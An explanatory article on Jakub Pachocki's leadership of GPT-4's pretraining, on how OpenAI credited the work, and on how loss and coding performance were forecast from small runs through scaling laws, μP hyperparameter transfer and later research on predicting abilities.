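# Jakub Pachocki's role in GPT-4 and the forecasting of its performance

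## What did Pachocki lead in the making of GPT-4?

Jakub Pachocki led the pretraining of GPT-4, the first and largest stage of its training. GPT-4 is a large language model, a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Pachocki, a Polish computer scientist, won programming competitions and earned a doctorate in computer science at Carnegie Mellon University before joining OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, in 2017. He has been OpenAI's chief scientist since May 2024.

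OpenAI released GPT-4 on Tuesday 14 March 2023. Guzman (2023), in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*, described it that day as a much anticipated update to the technology behind ChatGPT. The model accepts text and images and produces text. It scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored around the bottom 10%. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computation, the construction of the dataset and the training method, on grounds of competition and safety. But it ends with a long list of credits, which is the best public evidence of who led each part of the work.

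### How OpenAI trained GPT-4

Pretraining started from a very large body of text, some of it public, such as web pages, and some licensed from other companies. Software cuts the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and the network predicts each token from the ones before it. The loss measures how bad these predictions are. If the network gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, the loss on that token is −ln *p*, which is about 0.69 when *p* is one half and about 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred. Training aims to lower the average loss over many tokens.

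Optimization methods reduce the loss. A network's behaviour depends on internal numbers called parameters. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion of them. For each batch of text, the training software works out how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the loss, nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, and goes on to the next batch. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) described AI as, to a first approximation, the product of repeating this simple step many times on a vast amount of compute. The total amount of calculation is called the training compute. People have to choose some settings, called hyperparameters, in advance. The most familiar is the learning rate, which governs the size of each nudge. A rate that is too high can make the loss jump or keep rising, while one that is too low uses expensive compute for little progress.

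A pretrained model can continue a text but may not respond to a question with an answer. Post-training turns it into a usable assistant. OpenAI did this mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and further training makes the better-rated kinds of answers more likely. Ryan Lowe, who co-led the company's alignment team, told Kahn (2023) that this stage took about six months (*With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe…’*).

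OpenAI wrote in its launch post, *GPT-4*, that the model's capabilities seemed to come primarily from pretraining. Its exam results support this, since the pretrained and post-trained models did equally well on average on multiple-choice questions. But on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model can tell correct statements from appealing falsehoods, the pretrained model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and the large gain came after post-training. By leading pretraining, Pachocki therefore led the work behind most of what GPT-4 could do, but less of the work that shaped how it behaved.

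Over two years, OpenAI rebuilt its training software and designed a supercomputer with Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. It trained GPT-3.5 as a "test run" of the new system, then found and fixed some bugs. OpenAI says the GPT-4 run that followed was more stable than any of its earlier runs, and that GPT-4 was its first large model whose training performance it could accurately forecast.

### "Overall lead, optimization lead"

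OpenAI credits Pachocki as "Overall lead, optimization lead" for pretraining, one of six areas in its main credits for GPT-4. The others are long context (the handling of long inputs), vision, reinforcement learning and alignment, evaluation and analysis, and deployment. The 18 core contributors to pretraining are listed alphabetically, and only Pachocki's title includes the word "overall".

OpenAI defined neither title, but it is fairly clear from the optimization problem itself that an optimization lead is responsible for the rule for updating the parameters, the learning rate and other hyperparameters, how those settings change during the run, and what to do when the loss does not fall as expected. GPT-4's size made this harder. Engineers can train a small model many times under different settings and keep the best. OpenAI wrote that extensive tuning of this kind was not feasible for a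 run as large as GPT-4's. The team therefore needed methods that it could work out on small models and trust on a large one.

Pachocki's 2016 doctorate was on faster algorithms for convex optimization, a problem related to training a neural network but mathematically easier. He also co-wrote *Tensor Programs V*, a 2022 paper by Greg Yang and colleagues on transferring hyperparameters from small networks to large ones, which OpenAI listed in the GPT-4 report's references. Three of the paper's other co-authors, Szymon Sidor, David Farhi and Nick Ryder, were core contributors to GPT-4's pretraining.

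Pachocki's name appears on six further lines, without a title on any of them:

- "Distributed training infrastructure", the software that spreads one model's training across many chips.
- "Optimization & architecture", which joins the update methods to the design of the network.
- "Training run babysitting", the job of watching a long run and stepping in when a machine fails or the loss jumps.
- "OpenAI Evals library", a framework for testing models that the company released as open source.
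- "Capability evaluations", tests of what the model could do.
- "Blog post & paper content", the writing that accompanied the release.

Pachocki has no credit for the pretraining work on data, hardware correctness or compute cluster scaling. He also has no credits in long context, vision, reinforcement learning and alignment, or deployment.

### Two meanings of "vision"

Daniel Levy, not Pachocki, is credited as "Overall vision co-lead, optimization lead" in the "Vision" area, which covers GPT-4's ability to take in images. Jamie Kiros, Hyeonwoo Noh and Raul Puri were the other overall co-leads there. Levy's credit is easy to mistake for Pachocki's, partly because both are listed on the same line for optimization and architecture in pretraining. OpenAI's separate credits for image input, *GPT‑4V(ision) technical work and authors* (2023), again list Levy as optimization lead and do not include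 Pachocki.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised Pachocki's "technical vision", a phrase that can also cause confusion. "Vision" here means a sense of where a project should go and has nothing to do with images. Analytics India Magazine reported in March 2023 that Altman singled out Pachocki as a driving force behind the pretraining effort and thought OpenAI would not have got where it was without him. The praise agrees with the formal credit, but it came from the head of the company around the launch of its product, and Altman named no particular decision or invention of Pachocki's.

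### How the team divided the work

Within optimization, Sidor was vice lead and Farhi was "Manager of optimization team". OpenAI thus seems to have separated technical leadership from people management. It did the same with data, where Qiming Yuan led dataset sourcing and processing while Wojciech Zaremba managed the team. Ryder was "Architecture & data lead", with Alex Paino as vice lead. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, led infrastructure, and Christopher Berner led supercomputing. Smaller jobs also had leads, with Trevor Cai responsible for throughput, Kyle Kosic for uptime and stability, Mikhail Pavlov for software correctness, and Michael Petrov for hardware correctness.

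Outside pretraining, John Schulman was overall lead of reinforcement learning and alignment, and Barret Zoph was "Overall training lead" there. Mo Bavarian and Benjamin Sokolowsky co-led the forecasting of the model's capabilities, which was part of evaluation. The "overall" in Pachocki's title therefore covers only pretraining, and no one has the title of overall lead for GPT-4 as a whole.

A list like this is good evidence of who was responsible for what, because the company published it under its own name at the time, and colleagues would have noticed a false claim. Farhi is the only person listed under "Authorship & credit attribution", so a manager from Pachocki's own part of the project apparently handled the credits. Farhi was well placed to know the work but was not a disinterested outsider.

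GPT-4's credit list is poor evidence of anyone's share of the work, and counting entries does not help much. Hou (2023), in *Glimpse into OpenAI Org from GPT4*, found 815 entries for 284 people, an average of 2.87 each. Pachocki has seven, but Chelsea Voss, whose title was "Eval execution lead", has eight. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist at the time, has one, under "Additional contributions", with no description of what he did. The titles also don't show who had the decisive ideas, who overruled whom, or how the run would have gone under a different lead.

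In *Jakub and Szymon*, a blog post written after Pachocki had become chief scientist, Altman said that Pachocki and Sidor together "led GPT-4 pretraining" and had not had enough public credit. The formal list, however, names Sidor only as vice lead for optimization. The two accounts are compatible if Sidor's influence was wider than his title, which is plausible given how closely the pair worked, but "Pachocki led pretraining" leaves out someone whom Altman considered a joint leader.

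### Pachocki's own account

In the week of the launch, Pachocki played down GPT-4's novelty to reporters. He told MIT Technology Review for *GPT-4 is bigger and better than ChatGPT—but OpenAI won’t say why* (2023) that the recipe of making models larger "has not really changed much for years". GPT-3 had been more than 100 times the size of GPT-2. The difficulty lay in execution, which Pachocki compared to building a spaceship, where every small component has to be right and none may break. He suggested to Kahn that GPT-4's greater size and larger amount of pretraining data partly explained its improved accuracy. The TruthfulQA result is a reason not to make that claim any stronger.

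Two years later Pachocki and Sidor gave a fuller picture in *Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor* (2025), an interview for the podcast *Before AGI*. Most of what they described is general practice, and they did not tie the episodes to GPT-4. Day to day, Pachocki said, "you're looking for bugs". The bugs are hard to find because a network will usually learn something even when part of the setup is wrong. An ordinary program with a serious mistake often crashes, but a training run with one may carry on and produce a somewhat worse model, and nobody knows how good the model should have been. That is why they emphasized careful experiments. Researchers write all the software and control the whole setup, but they do not fully understand how networks learn, so in Pachocki's view they are in effect studying a natural phenomenon.

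Sidor's favourite example was a spike that sometimes appeared in training for no apparent reason. The two of them set aside a day to understand it and went through the mathematical operations one by one until they found the cause.

In another example, the batches of text were not "IID" (independent and identically distributed) when the pair began to look at pretraining. Each batch is supposed to be a random sample of the whole dataset, because the software uses it to estimate which way to move the parameters. Terabytes of text are awkward to handle, and engineers had taken a shortcut that broke this assumption. Such a shortcut can do more harm than it appears to. If the effects of *n* texts on the update have an average correlation of ρ, the batch is worth only about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent texts. With 1,000 texts and a correlation of 0.01, that is about 91. The pair spent a few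 days designing a fix and a few more building it, and saw modest improvements in learning. They valued the fix just as much because it gave them one less thing to worry about.

Sidor said that, as a first approximation, Pachocki would walk around thinking about how to study a problem, while Sidor would push to get data and bring back the results for Pachocki to think about. Sidor added that Pachocki is also a great engineer. Pachocki said that much of the difficulty in solving a problem is believing that it has a solution, and he credited Sidor's optimism with making a lot of their work possible.

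This experimental habit went back to their first large project together, a system that learned to play the video game Dota 2. They scaled up an existing learning method to find out why it would fail, but it kept working. In 2026 Pachocki still called large training runs experiments. He wrote that OpenAI's researchers put a lot of effort into principled algorithms and testable predictions, but the results still sometimes surprise them.

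## How did OpenAI predict GPT-4's loss from much smaller runs?

OpenAI trained a series of small models with the same methods as GPT-4, fitted a curve to their final losses, and extended the curve to GPT-4's size. The company called this "predictable scaling" and used it because the GPT-4 run was too large to repeat for tuning. The approach needs a formula for the curve that still holds far beyond the runs used to fit it, and training methods that behave the same way in small and large models. Other researchers had already published the formula. Pachocki, as optimization lead, was presumably responsible for the training methods, but OpenAI disclosed very little about them.

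### The scaling law

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu trained networks on portions of a dataset, each about twice the size of the one before. They tested translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, using roughly 50 years of processor time. In every case the error followed a power law, which means that each doubling of the data multiplied the error by about the same factor. The exponents had to be measured because nobody could derive them. Theory had mostly suggested −0.5 or −1, but the measured values lay between −0.07 and −0.35. At −0.5, halving the error takes four times as much data, while at −0.07 it takes about 20,000 times as much.

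In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI found that a language model's loss falls as a power law in model size, data and training compute. The exponent for compute was about −0.05, so ten times the compute lowered the loss by about 11%. Under this formula, enough compute would bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. Kaplan and colleagues knew this could not be right and wrote that performance "must flatten out eventually". The loss cannot reach zero because many sentences have several reasonable continuations, and no model can always know which one the writer chose.

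Later that year, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) added a constant to the power law in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*. The resulting formula fitted images, video and mathematical problems well. They called the constant the irreducible loss and interpreted it as an estimate of the data's own unpredictability, and the rest of the loss as a measure of how far the model still was from the true pattern. They could not yet estimate the constant meaningfully for language, even with data from the largest models. Nick Ryder, who later worked on GPT-4, was a co-author.

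For GPT-4, OpenAI used this form:

*L*(*C*) = *aC*ᵇ + *c*

Here *L* is the final loss and *C* is the training compute. The exponent *b* is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows, and *a* sets its size when *C* equals 1. The constant *c*, the irreducible loss, is only a fitted number that depends on the test data and on how the software splits text into tokens. The exponent *b* is not universal either. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that different experimental regimes can have different slopes, and so treats a scaling law as a local empirical model.

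### The test on OpenAI's own code

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss on its internal codebase. The codebase was large and convenient, and it was not in the training data, which matters because a model can do well on text it has partly memorized. OpenAI chose loss because it tends to be less noisy than other measures when comparing runs of very different sizes. The company kept using this test. *GPT 4.5* excerpts a discussion of that later model in which a team member said the codebase was still the best held-out data they had, and that they joked that a model "is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code).

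The GPT-4 Technical Report describes the small models as using "at most 10,000x less compute" than GPT-4, which taken literally would allow much larger models. Its graph shows that the largest models in the fit used about one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The report also gives a figure of one thousandth, but for a separate forecast of coding ability.

OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the GPT-4 run started, using only the small models and no partial results from the run itself. This made the test much harder, because the early part of a run contains a lot of information about the end. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025), for example, extrapolated partly finished runs to their final loss. In three of four sets of experiments, this gave a much smaller average error than using the current loss as the prediction.

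OpenAI reported that the curve predicted the final loss "with high accuracy". On the graph, GPT-4's loss is just over one bit per word, very close to the curve. A loss of one bit means giving the correct next word a probability of one half. The graph shows that the forecast worked, but OpenAI did not publish enough for outsiders to repeat the test. It gave no numerical error, no values for *a*, *b* or *c*, and no rules for choosing each model's hyperparameters, and it showed compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's.

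Such a forecast is useful even if nobody outside the company can check it, because it gives the team a benchmark for the finished model. Without one, training bugs are very hard to notice. If GPT-4's loss had ended well above the fitted curve, the team would have had a reason to look for a mistake that appeared only at large scale. A bug that hurt every model in a regular way would be harder to catch, since it would shift the whole curve and the final loss would still match the forecast.

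### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. GPT-4's compute is set at 1, and three small runs gave the losses in the table.

| Compute | Final loss | Fall from the previous run |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 2.262 | |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.796 | 0.466 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1.502 | 0.294 |

Each run has 100 times the compute of the one before. The second fall in loss is 0.631 times the first, and under the formula this ratio holds for every further hundredfold step. The next fall is therefore 0.294 × 0.631, or about 0.186, and the one after that is about 0.117. Subtracting both from 1.502 gives a forecast of 1.20 for the full run. Subtracting the infinite series of later falls as well gives an irreducible loss of 1.00. The fitted formula is *L* = 0.2*C*⁻⁰·¹ + 1.

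A power law without the constant gives a different answer. Drawn through the last two runs, it multiplies the loss by 1.502 / 1.796, or 0.836, at each hundredfold step and reaches 1.05 after two steps, which is a large error in a model's loss. Detecting the problem requires the smallest run as well. A pure power law through the two smallest runs would have put the third at 1.43 instead of 1.502, so the curve is already bending.

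Three runs are just enough to determine three unknown constants, but they leave no data to check the fit. Real fits use more runs. Even so, *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that predictions become less certain the further they extend beyond the small runs. An error in the exponent matters more with each tenfold increase in compute, and having to estimate the floor adds to the uncertainty.

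### Why small runs can mislead

The example assumes that the small runs were as well tuned as the large one. If the smallest run instead had a poor learning rate and finished at 2.312, only 0.05 too high, the same arithmetic would forecast 1.24 for the full run, and the apparent floor would rise from 1.00 to 1.11. A mistake in the large run would be worse. If the best learning rate for a small model is wrong for GPT-4, the forecast could be accurate for a well-tuned model, but OpenAI would still have used its compute to train a badly tuned one.

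The best settings change with a model's size. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) shows this with a simple image classifier whose width, the number of units in each hidden layer, ranged from 256 to 8,192. Under the usual setup, the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten over that range. The rate that worked best for the narrowest network gave very bad results on the widest one, and training sometimes failed altogether.

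A learning rate that works in a narrow network can be too large for a wide one because each unit sums signals from all the units in the layer before. At the start of training, the weights (the parameters that multiply these signals) are random, so the signals partly cancel and the sum of *n* of them grows only as √*n*. Training changes the weights in a coordinated way, so the changes reinforce each other and their sum grows as *n*. Increasing the width from 256 to 8,192, a factor of 32, therefore multiplies the random part of the sum by about 5.7 and the coordinated part by 32.

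Lowering the learning rate for the whole network does not solve this, because different layers need different rules. The word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token, change at a speed that does not depend on width. If engineers lower the learning rate everywhere to keep the output layer stable, a very wide model will hardly learn its embeddings.

### The remedy in *Tensor Programs V*

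*Tensor Programs V*, the paper that Pachocki co-wrote, develops a set of rules called the maximal update parametrization, or μP, which two of its other authors, Greg Yang and Edward Hu, had introduced earlier. The aim is for every layer to change at a similar rate regardless of width. With Adam, a widely used optimization method, multiplying the width by *m* calls for these changes:

| Weights | Variance of initial values | Learning rate |
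|---|---|---|
| Input, including word embeddings | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Hidden | Divided by *m* | Divided by *m* |
| Output | Divided by *m*² | Divided by *m* |

The usual setup divides the output variance only by *m* and leaves all the learning rates unchanged. In a transformer, the kind of network behind GPT models, μP also changes the scaling of attention, the operation that lets a model relate one token to others.

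Suppose engineers find that a learning rate of 0.0032 works best at width 256, and they want to train a model 16 times as wide, at width 4,096. They keep 0.0032 for the embeddings and divide it by 16, to 0.0002, for the hidden and output weights. They also divide the initial variance of the hidden weights by 16 and that of the output weights by 256. They don't have to search for a learning rate on the large model. The paper calls this procedure μTransfer.

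One test used BERT, a family of language models from Google. The researchers tried 256 combinations of settings on a model with about 13 million parameters and copied the best to BERT-large, which has 350 million. The search used about as much compute as pretraining BERT-large once. BERT-large then reached a test loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for a well-tuned published setup. When the researchers copied settings without the μP rules, training diverged, meaning the loss grew uncontrollably.

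They then tuned a 40-million-parameter model and transferred the settings to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters, 168 times as many. Tuning took 7% as much compute as pretraining the large model. The large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with the original settings, and performed about as well overall as the original GPT-3 model twice its size. Some of the improvement may have come from other differences between the two runs. The rerun mistakenly used a different form of attention, and the μTransfer model needed more precise arithmetic after numerical problems made its training diverge. The original 6.7-billion-parameter model also did better than the μTransfer model on one of the language tests when given several worked examples, scoring 79.1% against 74.7%.

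Nor did the method cover every setting. The theory concerned width, and the evidence for transfer across depth, batch size and training length was experimental. Settings that mainly prevent overfitting, such as weight decay, did not transfer. (Weight decay shrinks the parameters a little at each step.)

The GPT-4 report does not say that OpenAI trained the model with μP, and it cites *Tensor Programs V* only in a general list of related work. Pachocki and several of his co-authors on that paper worked on GPT-4's pretraining, and the paper addresses the problem OpenAI described, so I would be surprised if it had no influence on GPT-4. But there is no public evidence of how much it had. Instead of using μP, the team could have measured how the best settings changed across small models and extended that trend. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026)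 did this with fitted power laws, which clearly beat keeping the settings fixed when the budget grew 16-fold.

### What later research has found about transfer

Later work supports the basic idea but has changed the explanation for it. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) strengthened the mathematical case for transfer across widths. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues found in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) that μP's assumptions hold only briefly at the start of realistic training runs. After that, transfer depends mainly on weight decay, a setting *Tensor Programs V* had left outside its method, to keep updates comparable across widths. They could largely replace μP's scaling with a modified warmup, a period at the start of training when the learning rate rises gradually.

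Large runs also differ from small ones in more than width. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) confirmed that μP transfers the best peak learning rate across widths, but found that longer runs need a lower one. In *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026), an image model tuned with μP learned poorly when it was much deeper than the small model its settings came from. Anyone scaling up a language model usually makes it deeper and trains it for longer, so the width rules alone would not have been enough for GPT-4.

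Forecasting from small models can require trying many hyperparameters. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. With 4 combinations of hyperparameters at each size, they could see no scaling law. It was visible but imprecise with 64, and accurate only with 256. Larger models were less sensitive to the choice of hyperparameters. The share of random combinations that came close to the best loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. This is encouraging for developers who can afford only one large run, although these models were far smaller than GPT-4. It also means that the small runs need much of the careful tuning.

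*Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) points out that a training setup whose hyperparameters transfer reliably from small models to large ones may still reach a worse loss than another setup. OpenAI's accurate forecast is therefore evidence that its methods scaled predictably, but much weaker evidence that they were the best available.

### Forecasts that outsiders can check

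The closest public counterpart to OpenAI's test is Delphi, a set of language models from an open research project. According to Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the team preregistered a forecast for a model with 25 billion parameters, trained on 600 billion tokens. The forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss, and the large run used 300 times the compute of the runs used to fit the forecast. Unlike OpenAI, the team published its models, data sources and training recipe. The recipe includes a rule that lowers the learning rate as training data grows, which alone cuts the rate at 600 billion tokens to about a fifth of that in the 2.5-billion-token reference run.

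Because the Delphi results are public, other researchers can use them to compare forecasting methods. *Meta Models* (2026) used 81 smaller runs to predict the losses of seven larger ones. A standard formula with separate terms for model size and data missed the loss by 0.149 on average. The Delphi team's own forecast missed by 0.018, and a machine-learning model that corrected the standard formula missed by 0.009. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) addresses the related problem that several curves can fit the small runs almost equally well but predict different losses for the large one. It gives an algorithm for finding the highest loss that any sufficiently good fit would predict.

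The method also works outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law to models of particle-physics data. It then predicted five later models, which used up to 113 times the compute of the largest run in the fit, with a maximum error of 0.66%.

These results make OpenAI's account of GPT-4 more believable, since other teams have now done something similar in the open. They do not quite match it, because OpenAI extrapolated by a factor of about 10,000, while Delphi extrapolated by a factor of about 300. OpenAI's close match over that range is impressive, but it is one forecast for one model, and OpenAI has not released the numbers others would need to work out how much of the accuracy was luck.

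## Could OpenAI also predict what GPT-4 would be able to do?

OpenAI could predict some of it. Before GPT-4 finished training, the company forecast how often the model would solve certain programming problems, and most of the forecasts were close. It left out the hardest problems, though, and acknowledged that some other abilities were still hard to predict. Researchers have since improved on its methods, but their forecasts still work best over short ranges and on tasks that smaller models can already sometimes do.

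### Why the loss was not enough

The loss is an average over all the tokens in a text, and most of them have little to do with any particular skill. Suppose that 5 tokens in every 1,000 are the answers to sums. If a model raises its probability for those answers from 1% to 50%, it has more or less learned to do the sums, but its average loss falls by only about 0.02. Another model could get the same fall by raising its probability for every correct token by a fiftieth, say from 50% to 51%, and still be very bad at sums, so the loss alone would not distinguish the two models.

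How loss relates to performance on a task also depends on the text used to measure the loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) compared models trained on two collections of web data, C4 and RedPajama. Among models with equal loss on C4 text, those trained on RedPajama scored higher on CoQA, a question-answering test, but among models with equal loss on computer code, those trained on C4 scored higher. OpenAI therefore could not simply convert its forecast of GPT-4's loss on the company's own code into a forecast for other tasks.

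Loss is still a useful guide to capabilities. In their later work on small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues rely on a finding that models with the same loss have the same capabilities if they share the same pretraining data, even when their sizes or designs differ. But someone has to test a model at a given loss to learn what those capabilities are, and GPT-4 was heading for a lower loss than any earlier OpenAI model. Two years later, OpenAI's staff were still puzzled by the link between loss and capabilities. *GPT 4.5* quotes one of them as saying that the test loss is predictable, and that lowering it brings greater intelligence in "intangible, amazing, mysterious ways".

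*Retrospective on GPT-4 Predictions* describes an outsider's attempt to predict GPT-4's abilities from its loss. The author first estimated the loss, then used it to predict a score of 79.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. GPT-4 scored 86.4% and GPT-3.5 had scored 70.0%, so the predicted improvement was a little over half of the actual one. Some of the error may have come from the estimated loss, since OpenAI had not published the real one.

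### The HumanEval forecast

OpenAI credits Mo Bavarian and Benjamin Sokolowsky, not Pachocki, as co-leads of capability prediction. The forecast depended on training methods that behaved predictably across model sizes, which was Pachocki's area, but using that regularity to predict programming performance was a separate job.

They used HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. The model reads a description of a function and writes the code, and software runs tests on the result. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that pass. OpenAI found that pass rates approximately followed this formula:

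−mean(log pass rate) = *αC*⁻ᵏ

*C* is the training compute, and *α* and *k* are positive constants fitted to the smaller models. The mean is taken over a group of problems. As compute grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero, which corresponds to a pass rate of 100%. The formula does not need the extra constant that OpenAI used for the loss, because a good enough programmer could in principle solve every problem, whereas no model can predict every next word.

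OpenAI fitted the formula to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It registered its predictions before training finished, using only information available before training began. OpenAI did not point to a public record of the registration.

The report's graph covers only the third-easiest group, which has 23 problems. GPT-4's result lies very close to the curve. OpenAI wrote that the predictions for the other five groups were almost as accurate, and that the main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than forecast. It did not explain the shortfall or publish the figures for those groups. The miss could be small in practical terms, because the logarithm magnifies errors near 100%. If a model is predicted to pass 98% of the time but passes 95%, its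 pass rate is only three points too low, but its negative log pass rate is two and a half times the forecast.

### A worked example

Take invented values of *α* = 0.5 and *k* = 0.1, and set GPT-4's compute at 1. The formula then gives these results:

| Compute | −mean(log pass rate) | Geometric mean pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100,000 | 1.58 | 21% |
| 1/10,000 | 1.26 | 28% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.00 | 37% |
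| 1 | 0.50 | 61% |

A forecaster would have only the first three rows, where each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the middle column by about 0.79. Three more tenfold increases would lower it from 1.00 to 0.50, and undoing the logarithm gives a forecast of 61%.

The last column is a geometric mean because averaging logarithms amounts to multiplying the pass rates together and taking a root. This differs from the usual benchmark score. Two problems with pass rates of 90% and 41% have a geometric mean of 61% but an ordinary average of 65.5%. A forecast of the geometric mean could also be exactly right while giving little information about either problem. GPT-4's published HumanEval score of 67.0%, against 48.1% for GPT-3.5, is an ordinary score on the whole benchmark, and OpenAI did not claim to have predicted it.

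### What the test left out

The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single problem that a small model never solves would make the average minus infinity too. OpenAI therefore excluded the hardest problems and used only those that every model in the fit had solved at least once, given a large number of attempts. This can take a lot of computation, because a model with a true pass rate of 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one success.

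OpenAI hypothesized that its formula held for every problem in the set, but it could not test this on the ones it had to leave out. If a small model fails 30,000 times in a row, it might be slowly approaching its first success or making no progress, and its measured pass rate is zero either way. Developers would most like a warning about a dangerous ability while small models still fail every time.

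A measurable trend can also mislead, as it did with a task called Hindsight Neglect. The task came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a competition to find tasks on which larger models do worse. In one of the worked examples in the prompt, a man can play a game with a 91% chance of losing $900 and a 9% chance of winning $5. He plays and loses the $900. Asked whether he made the right decision, a model should answer no, because on average he would lose about $819. In other questions, a bad bet pays off by luck, and larger models had become more likely to judge such a bet by its outcome. Anyone extending that trend would have expected GPT-4 to do badly, but GPT-4 reversed it.

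OpenAI presented this as an example of a capability that remained hard to predict. The comparison was less controlled than the one for HumanEval, because the graph compared GPT-4 with older models from OpenAI's public service rather than with small models trained in the same way. Still, the example shows why an average over many problems is safer to extrapolate than a single task.

### Do new abilities appear suddenly?

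Researchers disagree about how often this kind of surprise should happen. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues drew attention to "emergent" abilities, where models do no better than chance at a task until they reach a certain size and then suddenly succeed. If such jumps are real, researchers may not be able to predict them from the results of small models.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps can come from the scoring. Suppose that an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if all ten are right. If the chance of getting each token right is independent of the others, steady progress on single tokens looks like this:

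| Each token right | Whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

On a graph of the right-hand column, the model seems to acquire the skill late and quickly, but the left-hand column would have made the improvement predictable. OpenAI chose the log pass rate for a similar reason. It distinguishes a success rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100, while an ordinary score would show both as roughly zero.

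The best answer to Schaeffer's argument is that finer scoring does not remove every jump. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) cites 2024 work by Zhengxiao Du and colleagues that tied some breaks in performance to thresholds in the pretraining loss. Until a model's loss falls below the threshold, its score on the task barely moves. Forecasters can predict when a future model will cross a known threshold, but they can't locate the threshold until some model has crossed it.

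For many tasks, some measurement improves steadily in small models before the ability itself appears, and the jump in ability is then largely an effect of how the task is scored. But the right measurement is much easier to identify afterwards. A developer who wants a warning has to choose it in advance, and Schaeffer's argument does not include a way to do that for an ability nobody has seen yet.

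### Later forecasts of task performance

Lourie and colleagues examined how common the difficult cases are in 2025. Of 46 tasks from an earlier study, they found that only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly enough to follow a simple formula based on the loss. On the other 28, scores fell, went up and down, jumped, showed no trend or were too noisy to use. Results on the same task could also follow different patterns in different laboratories. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one study but followed a smooth curve in another that used a different set-up.

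The 39% figure is a useful warning, but it is not the share of tasks that are impossible to forecast. The classification counted sudden S-shaped improvement as irregular, though another formula might fit it, and the data came from other people's experiments.

In a study at Apple, Krajewski and colleagues had more success with a formula almost identical to OpenAI's. They ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and predicted scores on 12 benchmarks directly from training compute. For models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute as those used to fit the formula, the average error was 2.0 percentage points, with errors of 1.7 points on HumanEval and 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They found the learning rate by tuning a small model and transferring the setting with a simplified version of μP, the method in the paper Pachocki co-wrote.

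These results conflict less than they seem to. Krajewski and colleagues controlled the whole training setup, as OpenAI did, and for these forecasts kept the ratio of training tokens to parameters fixed. They fitted the curves only to runs that scored at least five points above chance, so they too needed models that could already do some of the task. They also forecast across a 6.7-fold increase in compute, far smaller than OpenAI's 1,000-fold increase.

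Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested forecasts over a longer range. They adapted the GPT-4 formula, added a constant, and applied it to Pythia, a family of open models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters. The tasks were 128 school mathematics problems and 128 competition problems. They repeatedly hid the results of the models that used more compute, then used the remaining results to predict the performance of the model that used the most. On the school problems, the forecasts became reliable only when the fit included models with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. When the measure was success in at least one of 10,000 attempts, the fit had to include models with at least about a thirtieth of the target's compute.

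OpenAI's successful forecast covered a range ten times that hundredfold limit. Its success may not have been luck, because its models were much stronger than Pythia and it had selected problems with measurable pass rates. Still, given that limit, it is risky to assume that forecasts for other tasks would have worked equally well over the same range.

The Pythia fits also show that a curve can be badly misleading if taken literally. For single attempts at the school problems, the fitted constant was about 2, which implies that no amount of compute would raise the pass rate above roughly 14%. GPT-4 scored 92.0% on the same benchmark, though it had worked examples in its prompt and part of the benchmark's training set in its pretraining data.

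Schaeffer and colleagues also measured the probability that each model gave to a correct solution written in advance. This might help with problems small models never solve, because a model gives the solution some probability even if it never produces a correct answer itself. The constants in this version of the formula became stable using models with only about a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute. Its predictions were not more accurate overall, but stability over such a long range is promising for early warnings.

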